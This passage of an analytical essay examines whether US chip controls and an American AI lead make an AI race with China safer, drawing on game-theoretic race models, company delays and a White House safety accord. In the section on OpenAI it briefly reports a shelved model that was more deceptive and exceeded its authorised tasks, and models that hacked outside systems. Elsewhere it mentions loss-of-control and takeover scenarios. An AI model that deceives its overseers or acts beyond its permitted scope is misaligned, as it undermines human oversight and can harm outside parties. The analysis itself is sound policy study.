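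The article's most specific evidence comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one event, but it describes a plausible way for American policy to make Chinese AI less safe without threatening anyone's hold on power. The effect would come from rhetoric, which Washington could use while selling China more chips, and in 2026 it has done both.

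Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear to be racing but might feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. They also suggest that weaker states losing ground might let machines make nuclear launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials facing a choice to "risk omnicide or lose" might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. The race model shows how that could happen. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe success is worth only 0.1, while a reckless attempt with an 80% chance of disaster is worth 0.2. But fear of losing can also make the side that is ahead more reckless. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration already cites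 the risk of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI.

### Whether second place would be so bad

A ruler gambles when stopping is unbearable, and a state that is behind in AI may have perfectly bearable options. It could give up on the frontier, or follow at a distance and put its effort into using AI. (Formal race models produce laggards who give up as well as laggards who take risks out of frustration.)

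China seems to be doing well as a follower. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large service for accessing models, in late 2024 to a majority by 2026. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's capacity to innovate under U.S. export restrictions to better software, chips that comply with the restrictions, and models that need less compute.

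Cheap models can win many users without being the most capable. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July that the gap had narrowed since the controls began, but according to the autumn estimates it is widening. If Washington stops distillation, following the leader will cost more and being second will be less comfortable.

Beijing may also want something other than the lead in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the American idea of a race does not match how China frames its AI development. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The initiative's priorities are spreading AI through industry, growing the economy and coping with demographic change. The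 government also hasn't gathered the country's compute into one national project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need.

Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a country sprinting to build the best models above all else would not turn down the H200. China's refusal of the chip is good evidence against a sprint, but it is also consistent with a government preparing for a long race on its own chips. Several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and Beijing's goals could change if AI starts to look decisive.

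### What Chinese leaders would lose

Xi Jinping seems unlikely to lose office because a Chinese model came second. China has no elections in which voters could punish him. Its government also looks more like Goemans's fully repressive type, which prefers to settle, than like the Germany of 1916, where a hostile party held the most seats in parliament. A weak economy or a humiliation over Taiwan would probably threaten Xi more. Chinese leaders could come to see chip controls as a matter of political survival if they believed the controls would lead to either.

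The mechanism fits Chinese companies better. A start-up that is running out of money will fail if it does nothing. Its investors would keep most of the gains if a rushed release succeeded, but they can lose no more than they put in, however much damage the model does to others. Chinese start-ups also have much less money to work with. According to Transformer, Zhipu, a leading Chinese start-up, had raised around $2 billion in total, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI.

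The Chinese state limits this kind of gamble, because a founder who expects it to shut the company down after a disaster still has something to lose. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a model to the public, and regulators can fine, suspend or blacklist the company. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

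The Communist Party also has its own reason to fear a disaster, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control in China would threaten the Party's hold on the country before it threatened the US government. This gamble could therefore leave Chinese leaders far worse off than coming second would. In the worked example, the ruler settles once a worse defeat would take away more than a ninth of what his office is worth to him, and losing control of the country would take away all of it.

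This restrains Beijing only if its leaders believe that such a disaster could happen. Chinese rules since 2021 show that the government wants to control what AI systems publish, which is different from worrying that the systems will act on their own. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers everywhere to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. That would make policymakers less likely to attack a rival over it, but more likely to underestimate the danger from their own systems.

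## The case that the danger peaks at a middling gap

In the race model behind the case for a large lead, the more capable team always wins, so a laggard's AI never hurts anyone. If a laggard could sometimes win by rushing, a state moderately behind would have the most to gain from it. A state level with its rival has a good chance of winning without rushing, and one far behind would probably lose even if it rushed.

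*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this idea as a race between two states to deploy a technology that could harm them both. The paper is a preliminary draft on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), still cites the 2022 version.

### Deploying now or waiting

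Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, a state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. It also decides whether to wait or deploy the technology and, if it deploys, how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 2 can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better.

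Deployment can win the race, cause a disaster, or do neither, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win. The risk of disaster depends on how well the state understands the version it deploys. The risk is δ₀ for the best version the state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one level below that. A laggard at level 1 has no weaker version to deploy, so if it deploys at all, it runs the larger risk. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win safely, which is the reason to wait.

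A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, the enmity, which here is always below 1. When both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, but its attempt may have no effect and give the weaker state a turn. The weaker state can also learn faster than the leader and catch up.

### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues compare a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, to a tie at level 2. The comparison depends on enmity, *e*, and on what they call low-tech performance, here *p*, which is the chance that deploying the level-1 version ends the race (by victory or disaster) instead of having no effect. Their Proposition 2 uses the product *e* × *p* and a threshold, τ.

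| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the states do | Which is riskier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 2δ₁ | Both wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither (no risk) |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | The laggard waits, but tied states deploy the level-1 version | Tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys its best version, and tied states deploy the level-1 version | Gap |

The lower boundary follows from the choice two tied states face. If both wait, each wins half the time, so each expects to lose *e*/2. If one deploys the level-1 version, it causes a disaster with probability δ₁. With probability 1 − *p* the deployment doesn't end the race, and the state again expects to lose *e*/2. Its expected loss is therefore δ₁ + (1 − *p*) × *e*/2, which is less than *e*/2 when *e* × *p* is greater than 2δ₁. If δ₁ is 1% and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, tied states stop waiting once the level-1 version has more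 than a 4% chance of ending the race.

The threshold τ is higher because a laggard that deploys the same version runs the larger risk, δ₀. Below τ, that risk makes it wait, and catching up would make it bolder. Above τ, it deploys anyway, and catching up would make it safer, because it could then deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better. With δ₀ at 11% and δ₁ at 1%, the values in one of the paper's examples, τ lies between 0.02 and 0.15.

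The proposition holds if δ₁ is low, δ₀ is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough, though the same pattern appeared over a wide range of other values. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so the results describe rivals who manage to settle on the safest behaviour available to them. The pattern also holds when the risk is private. When the risk is shared, the leader has an extra reason to hurry, because winning quickly stops the laggard from causing a disaster.

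With so few knowledge levels, the model mostly compares a gap with a tie, so it doesn't show risk rising and then falling as the gap widens. In a version with no safe top level, a large gap is riskier than a small one when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but low-tech performance is fixed and doesn't fall as the leader moves ahead. A peak in the middle requires the further assumption that a state far enough behind has nothing it could win with. Stafford and colleagues make this assumption in their discussion, where they write that risk is often lowest when a laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners. For China, the number of months it trails matters less than whether its AI could win if Beijing rushed it into use.

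### A worked example

A simplified version with a single decision shows how the peak arises. It treats the leader's behaviour as fixed and leaves out learning. Let *d* be the chance that rushing causes a disaster, *w* the chance that rushing wins, and *v* the chance of winning without rushing. If the laggard plays safe, its expected loss is *e*(1 − *v*). If it rushes, its expected loss is *d* + *e*(1 − *w* − *d*). Rushing is the better choice when

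*e*(*w* + *d* − *v*) > *d*.

If enmity is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 10%, a state rushes only when the left side exceeds 0.1. At a tie, if rushing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the left side is 0.088 and the state waits. At a middling gap, where rushing raises the chance from 5% to 15%, the left side is 0.16 and the laggard rushes. At a huge gap, where rushing raises the chance from 0% to 2%, the left side is 0.096 and the laggard waits.

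Under the same condition, rushing must add *d*(1 − *e*)/*e* to the chance of winning, and this amount shrinks as enmity, *e*, grows.

| Situation | What rushing adds to the chance of winning | Enmity 0.4 (needs 15 points) | Enmity 0.8 (needs 2.5 points) | Enmity 0.9 (needs 1.1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tie | 1 point | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Middling gap | 10 points | Waits | Gambles | Gambles |
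| Huge gap | 2 points | Waits | Waits | Gambles |

Greater enmity widens the range of dangerous gaps at both ends. When enmity is 0.95, the state that is behind needs only half a point, and it gambles in all three situations. A government that thinks losing is nearly as bad as a disaster will gamble on poor odds, and pushing it further behind won't stop it until its odds are practically zero.

The leader's carelessness has a similar effect. Suppose the leader would cause a disaster one time in five if it won. The laggard's average loss from being beaten then rises from 0.8 to 0.84, and the laggard at the huge gap gambles, because it now needs only 1.9 points. A leader that uses its lead to improve safety also gives its rival less reason to rush.

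The example is safe at a tie only on the assumption that rushing adds very little there. In what modellers call a decisive race, where a small advantage in performance nearly always brings victory, a tied state might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by skipping its tests. The tie would then be the most dangerous situation. Armstrong and colleagues' model is decisive in this sense, which is much of the reason a wide gap looks safer in it. If luck plays a large part, being level is less frightening, because a careful state still has about an even chance of winning.

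### When the front-runner pauses and its rival doesn't

A more recent model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), combines the two patterns. It examines when two states would choose to stop developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Each state either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Losing control harms everybody by an amount *C*, measured against the value of a safe victory, so at *C* = 2 it is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

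As the front-runner's advantage grows, it becomes willing to pause at a lower *C*, because it will probably win without racing. The laggard needs a higher *C* to pause, because pausing makes its defeat nearly certain. If the winner takes everything and the more capable state usually wins, two equal states will each pause if the other does, as long as *C* is above about 1.6. When the front-runner is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both race or both pause, it will pause at any *C* if its rival pauses too, but the laggard will pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

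Their formulas also give the risk of disaster at each gap. With *C* at 2, it comes out as follows.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both behave alike | Front-runner | Laggard | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (a tie) | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses if its rival does | 0% or 15% |
| 73% | Races | Races | 15% |
| 88% | Pauses | Races | 6% |
| 95% | Pauses | Races | 3% |

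In this model, the risk peaks at a modest gap if two equal states would trust each other to pause. When the front-runner has a 73% chance of winning, the laggard no longer wants to pause, and the front-runner isn't far enough ahead to let it race alone. At wider gaps the laggard keeps racing, but the risk falls because it wins less often and only the winner can cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can cause a disaster with whatever it deploys, which is closer to the danger from a Chinese developer that releases an unsafe model while trailing.

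The peak depends on how much governments fear losing control. If *C* is 1, both states race in the first three rows, and the risk stays at 15% until the front-runner is almost certain to win. If *C* is 5, both pause at every gap, though when they are tied each has to trust the other to pause too.

Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But most of the polls they cite were of Americans, and when the United States is well ahead, the pause depends on how much Beijing fears losing control.

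### Where China might be on the curve

If China were almost level with the United States, tighter chip controls could push it back into the range where rushing seems worth the risk. If it were already in that range, the same controls could leave it too far behind for rushing to be worthwhile. Selling it more chips could also make it safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for middle powers watching a race between the United States and China. When a laggard is ready to gamble, the world might be safer if other countries helped it catch up, or helped the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gave up. Stafford and colleagues prefer lowering enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying the riskiest technology.

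We can't tell which side of the peak China is on from estimates that put it anywhere from a few months to nine months behind. We would have to convert those months into a chance of winning, with and without rushing, and no race of this kind has ever finished. Nobody can measure enmity either, because governments exaggerate it in public and may not know what they would risk until they have to choose. The existing evidence doesn't suggest that enmity is at its maximum. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls.

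The risk of disaster is no easier to estimate. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models how two AI powers might agree to pause, uses 75% for development at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, and 25% as a lower case. In the worked example, raising *d* from 15% to 75% multiplies by five what rushing must add before the laggard gambles.

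It seems fairly clear that neither country has AI today that would give it a decisive victory if it skipped the safety tests. In the model's terms, low-tech performance is close to zero, and both sides should wait. If that is right, chip controls matter less for how much risk China takes in 2026 than for where it stands when AI becomes powerful enough to bring such a victory.

The danger therefore depends on how the gap changes over time. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium expects the compute gap to widen until 2027. Whether it then narrows depends on China's chip factories. If it does, China could pass through the dangerous range twice, first as it falls behind and again, with more capable AI, as it catches up. Controls that hold China back for only a few years may be worse for safety than either lasting strict controls or no controls.

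In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has fewer and fewer ideas left to copy. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Slowing the leader alone can raise the risk to the world, because the follower then catches up when AI is at its most dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Cutting the follower's research or its access to the leader's ideas gains more time.

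This is a good argument for chip controls, but it has one large omission. Gan's follower moves along a path set in advance and doesn't become more reckless when it loses chips, so the model includes the benefit of holding China back but not the recklessness that worries critics. Gan explicitly presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

Sharing safety research with China can raise the risk of disaster instead of lowering it, depending on how far behind China is. In the worked example, halving the risk of disaster to 5% also halves what rushing must add to be worthwhile at enmity 0.8, to 1.25 points. The laggard at the huge gap, which had been waiting, now gambles, and the risk rises from nothing to 5%. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their full model. In one case with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back while the risk of deploying their best version is above 20%,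 but once it falls below 17%, they deploy it at every stage of the race. The danger comes from small improvements, which do less harm between bitter rivals because they would have deployed anyway.

### Deals that need the right gap

A state that is behind but has a real chance of winning is dangerous, but the leader also has a reason to bargain with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models such a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. In the model, two states do research, which also causes accidents that hurt both. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, with more for the state that is ahead, and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that decides the race.

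The leader can offer to share technology if the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race starts again.

In their main example, the states can make this deal only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader expects to win anyway and won't share. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when the ordinary benefits of AI are moderately large and the prize for winning is high. High stakes help because they frighten the leader into sharing. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse it.

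If the ordinary benefits are small, a state that is far enough behind drops out of the race, and no deal is necessary. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager likewise note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that a competitor who learns it is far behind may concede. AI already brings large ordinary benefits, so China would have reason to keep developing it even with no hope of winning.

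Stafford and Trager count not imposing export controls as a form of sharing, so Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint. But if the controls work, they also make Washington less interested in offering a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal and the leader less willing to offer one, which only half supports Anthropic's expectation that a large lead would make cooperation easier. The deal would also leave the laggard permanently behind, and Salib thinks Beijing would refuse that.

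Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first drafts by the United States and the Soviet Union only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in late 1967, and the final version promised the others help with civil nuclear technology. On this reading, the superpowers made this concession because some of those countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they weren't too close. One historian they cite disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and argues that the United States hadn't committed itself to helping anyone.

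The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on what the states would trade. A country can run a power station without building a bomb, and inspectors can tell the difference, but the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a dangerous model. Some deals in Stafford and Trager's model survive even when the state that is behind can do research in secret, for instance if the decisive breakthrough is a long way off. Neither government can count on the breakthrough being that distant, because AI companies are now debating how to slow down before their systems improve themselves.

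Fudenberg and Koh reach a less comfortable result for supporters of chip controls. They model two companies and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no risk by racing until it catches up. When the danger is great enough, the companies can settle into a pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the follower races until it is level, and both then move at that speed.

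When the danger is moderate, the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level. In one example, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a rival who will never stop racing and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races. When the danger is high, the leader gains by slowing down briefly before racing again, even against a rival who will never stop. In the equilibrium with pacing, the leader lets its advantage disappear. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the chip controls, which would mean asking Beijing to slow down while China is still behind.

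## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

The case for a large American lead assumes that the leader will use it to be careful. In 2026 the leading American developers began saying they wanted to slow down, and one postponed a training run, so the assumption can be compared with what companies do.

### What spending a lead would look like

A developer can give up part of its lead by testing a finished model longer before using or releasing it, or by delaying training of the next one. It can also move staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.

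Whether moving computing power to safety research slows an AI company down depends on where the power comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies that each put 50% of their compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Under Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, a company that moves 10 points from capability research to safety progresses about 11% more slowly and learns about safety 37% faster. If it takes the 10 points from serving customers instead, it learns about safety just as fast and loses revenue, but none of its lead.

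Some delays are not sacrifices. A company may hold back a model because it doesn't work well enough to sell, or run tests that it would have run even without a lead.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from its capability teams to alignment and related work.

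According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic has also paused some model launches. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei describes this wait as an experiment.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back by six weeks, it would have given up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

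The loss of progress is probably far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models while they wait. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a full week would be less than 4% of a six-month lead.

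The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new model. Each model helps to build the next, so the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines their figures with Lifland's, and includes the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

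| Wait before using a new model for capability research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's figures assume that companies apply the wait to every small model improvement. The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

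Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time, since 126 days is about a third of a year. But his proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait. If China didn't slow down, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of a 6-to-12-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because Chinese developers get much of their progress by copying American ones.

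Anthropic's own steps therefore use up between a few days and five weeks of its lead. This range excludes the effect of transferring staff, which nobody has estimated, and any gain in security. Better security could more than offset the delay, because a thief who took the model weights could wipe out the lead overnight.

It is also hard to tell whether the delay is a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, although Anthropic's employees could reveal it if the delay were a sham.

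### Whether the lead over China made the difference

Another reader of the post suggested that American companies had slowed down partly because the crackdown on distillation had set Chinese developers back. Supporters of a large lead predict this effect, and the timing fits, because estimates of the American lead grew during the autumn.

But Amodei gave different reasons in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A developer this frightened might slow down regardless of its lead.

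Amodei's November essay is less strict than the argument Rhodium Group describes, in which the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He asks Congress for three bills to that end, including one on chip security.

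Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. On this view, the existing lead allows small precautions, but a longer slowdown would require holding China back.

### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

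Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so the cancellation is in one way better evidence of caution than Anthropic's delay. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 29 September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The United States was already months ahead of China when the executives dismissed the warnings. OpenAI seems to have become more cautious after the summer's incidents rather than after a change in the US lead.

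On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each limit. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI gives up nothing under the plan until its rivals accept it.

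### The nearest rival is American

Suppose an American company is two months ahead of another American company and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and making its next model safe takes six months. If both American companies do the work, the first is still two months ahead of the Chinese developer when it finishes. If only the first does it, the second overtakes it after two months. Tighter chip controls might put the Chinese developer 14 months behind, but the second American company would still be only two months behind.

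The situation is much the same by Amodei's own figures, which are a few months between American companies and 6 to 12 months between the countries. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries are both under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a commercial reason for this pressure: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

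Amodei replies that good practice spreads. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He admits a tension in this, because a company has more influence when it leads, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

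The mechanism probably works better for some precautions than for others. Letting in outside evaluators does little to weaken a company's competitive position, so rivals can readily copy it, but a rival that copies a slowdown gives up its chance to overtake the leader.

### What more competitors do to the pace

According to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that splitting the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Chip controls might increase the American share of the world's computing power, but they don't change how many American companies divide it. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the companies in the Bueno de Mesquita model make their decisions only once, so none can slow down in response to another's restraint. A pacing agreement would depend on such responses.

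Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much compute to spend on capability research. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. But going faster also leaves the company less time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three companies.

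Consider one company deciding whether to take an extra month. The month costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff, simply because the payoff comes later. It also lowers the company's chance of the prize, which costs another 2.5%. In return, the company makes only its own third of the industry's risk smaller. It will take the month only if the same delay by all three companies would cut the total risk by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.)

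If a rule delays all three by a month, no one's chance of winning the prize changes. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.25%, which is 33 times less.

| How companies set the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
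| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three, delaying them at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule for three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three slows to the pace of the unlimited rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

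Gan's model has no foreign competitor, so the three companies race equally hard whether China is a month behind or five years behind. A 12-month US lead has no effect on the risk without a rule, but with one, the companies could use the whole lead to reduce the risk from 75% to 47%. The unlimited rule would delay them by 51 months, more than twice the upper end of Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months.

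These numbers come from a scenario in which Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The model shows how strong competition would have to be for them to spend that much, but it can't show that competition makes real companies race.

If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of the AI Futures Project's 75%, the unlimited rule would still cut it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition would make the companies settle at 50%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, although respondents weren't asked to assume a race at full speed.

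The model also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the race. When four or five companies spend 95% of their compute on capability research and 5% on safety, they have none left to sell. Real companies need the revenue, so they probably couldn't race that hard.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to Gan, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

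*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and companies need not publish their audit results. The text allows that these steps might later become law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

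Gan expects the race to stay as fast under the accord, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. The accord's audits might still make the race safer. If they led every company to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by spending more on capability research. That reduction is about three-quarters of the one from the 12-month delay. But the accord doesn't set a share of compute for safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term.

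### What it would take to slow everyone

In Gan's model, the companies would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, since none of them could then get ahead. But Chinese developers would read the same papers, so a country that wants to keep its lead can hardly use this method.

A binding rule avoids that problem but needs a law, or at least the government's permission. Gan notes that even the meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be setting standards together. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and set speed limits for every frontier company.

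Such a rule also needs a way to catch cheating quickly. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a company can race before its rival can respond, the more it gains by breaking a pacing arrangement. This is a good argument for the evaluators with employee-like access that Amodei wants inside every company, since they could report a secret training run while it was still happening.

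Lifland doubts that even a well-enforced American rule would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

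## What rivals believe about each other's progress

A government reacts to the gap it thinks exists, which may differ from the real gap. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead drops precautions it could have kept. The risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%, although neither side's AI has changed. Tighter chip controls may widen the real gap, but they make the leader more careful only if it notices that the gap has widened.

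### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Weight of capability | Nobody knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Normal | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | Normal | 50% | 67% | 67% |
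| 0.5 | Double | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | Double | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When capability has its normal weight, the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams counts as much as a full set of precautions. When that weight is doubled, the difference counts twice as much, so a team gains less by dropping precautions.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every race it might be in. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the weight is normal and both teams plan to take every precaution. If one team drops a tenth of its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this adds about 0.05 to its expected payoff. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it now runs a 10% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The gain and loss cancel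 out, so the team keeps its precautions.

Teams become less cautious when they learn how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak drops precautions because it would rarely win while taking them, and one that learns its rival is close drops them because giving up a little safety may be enough to get ahead.

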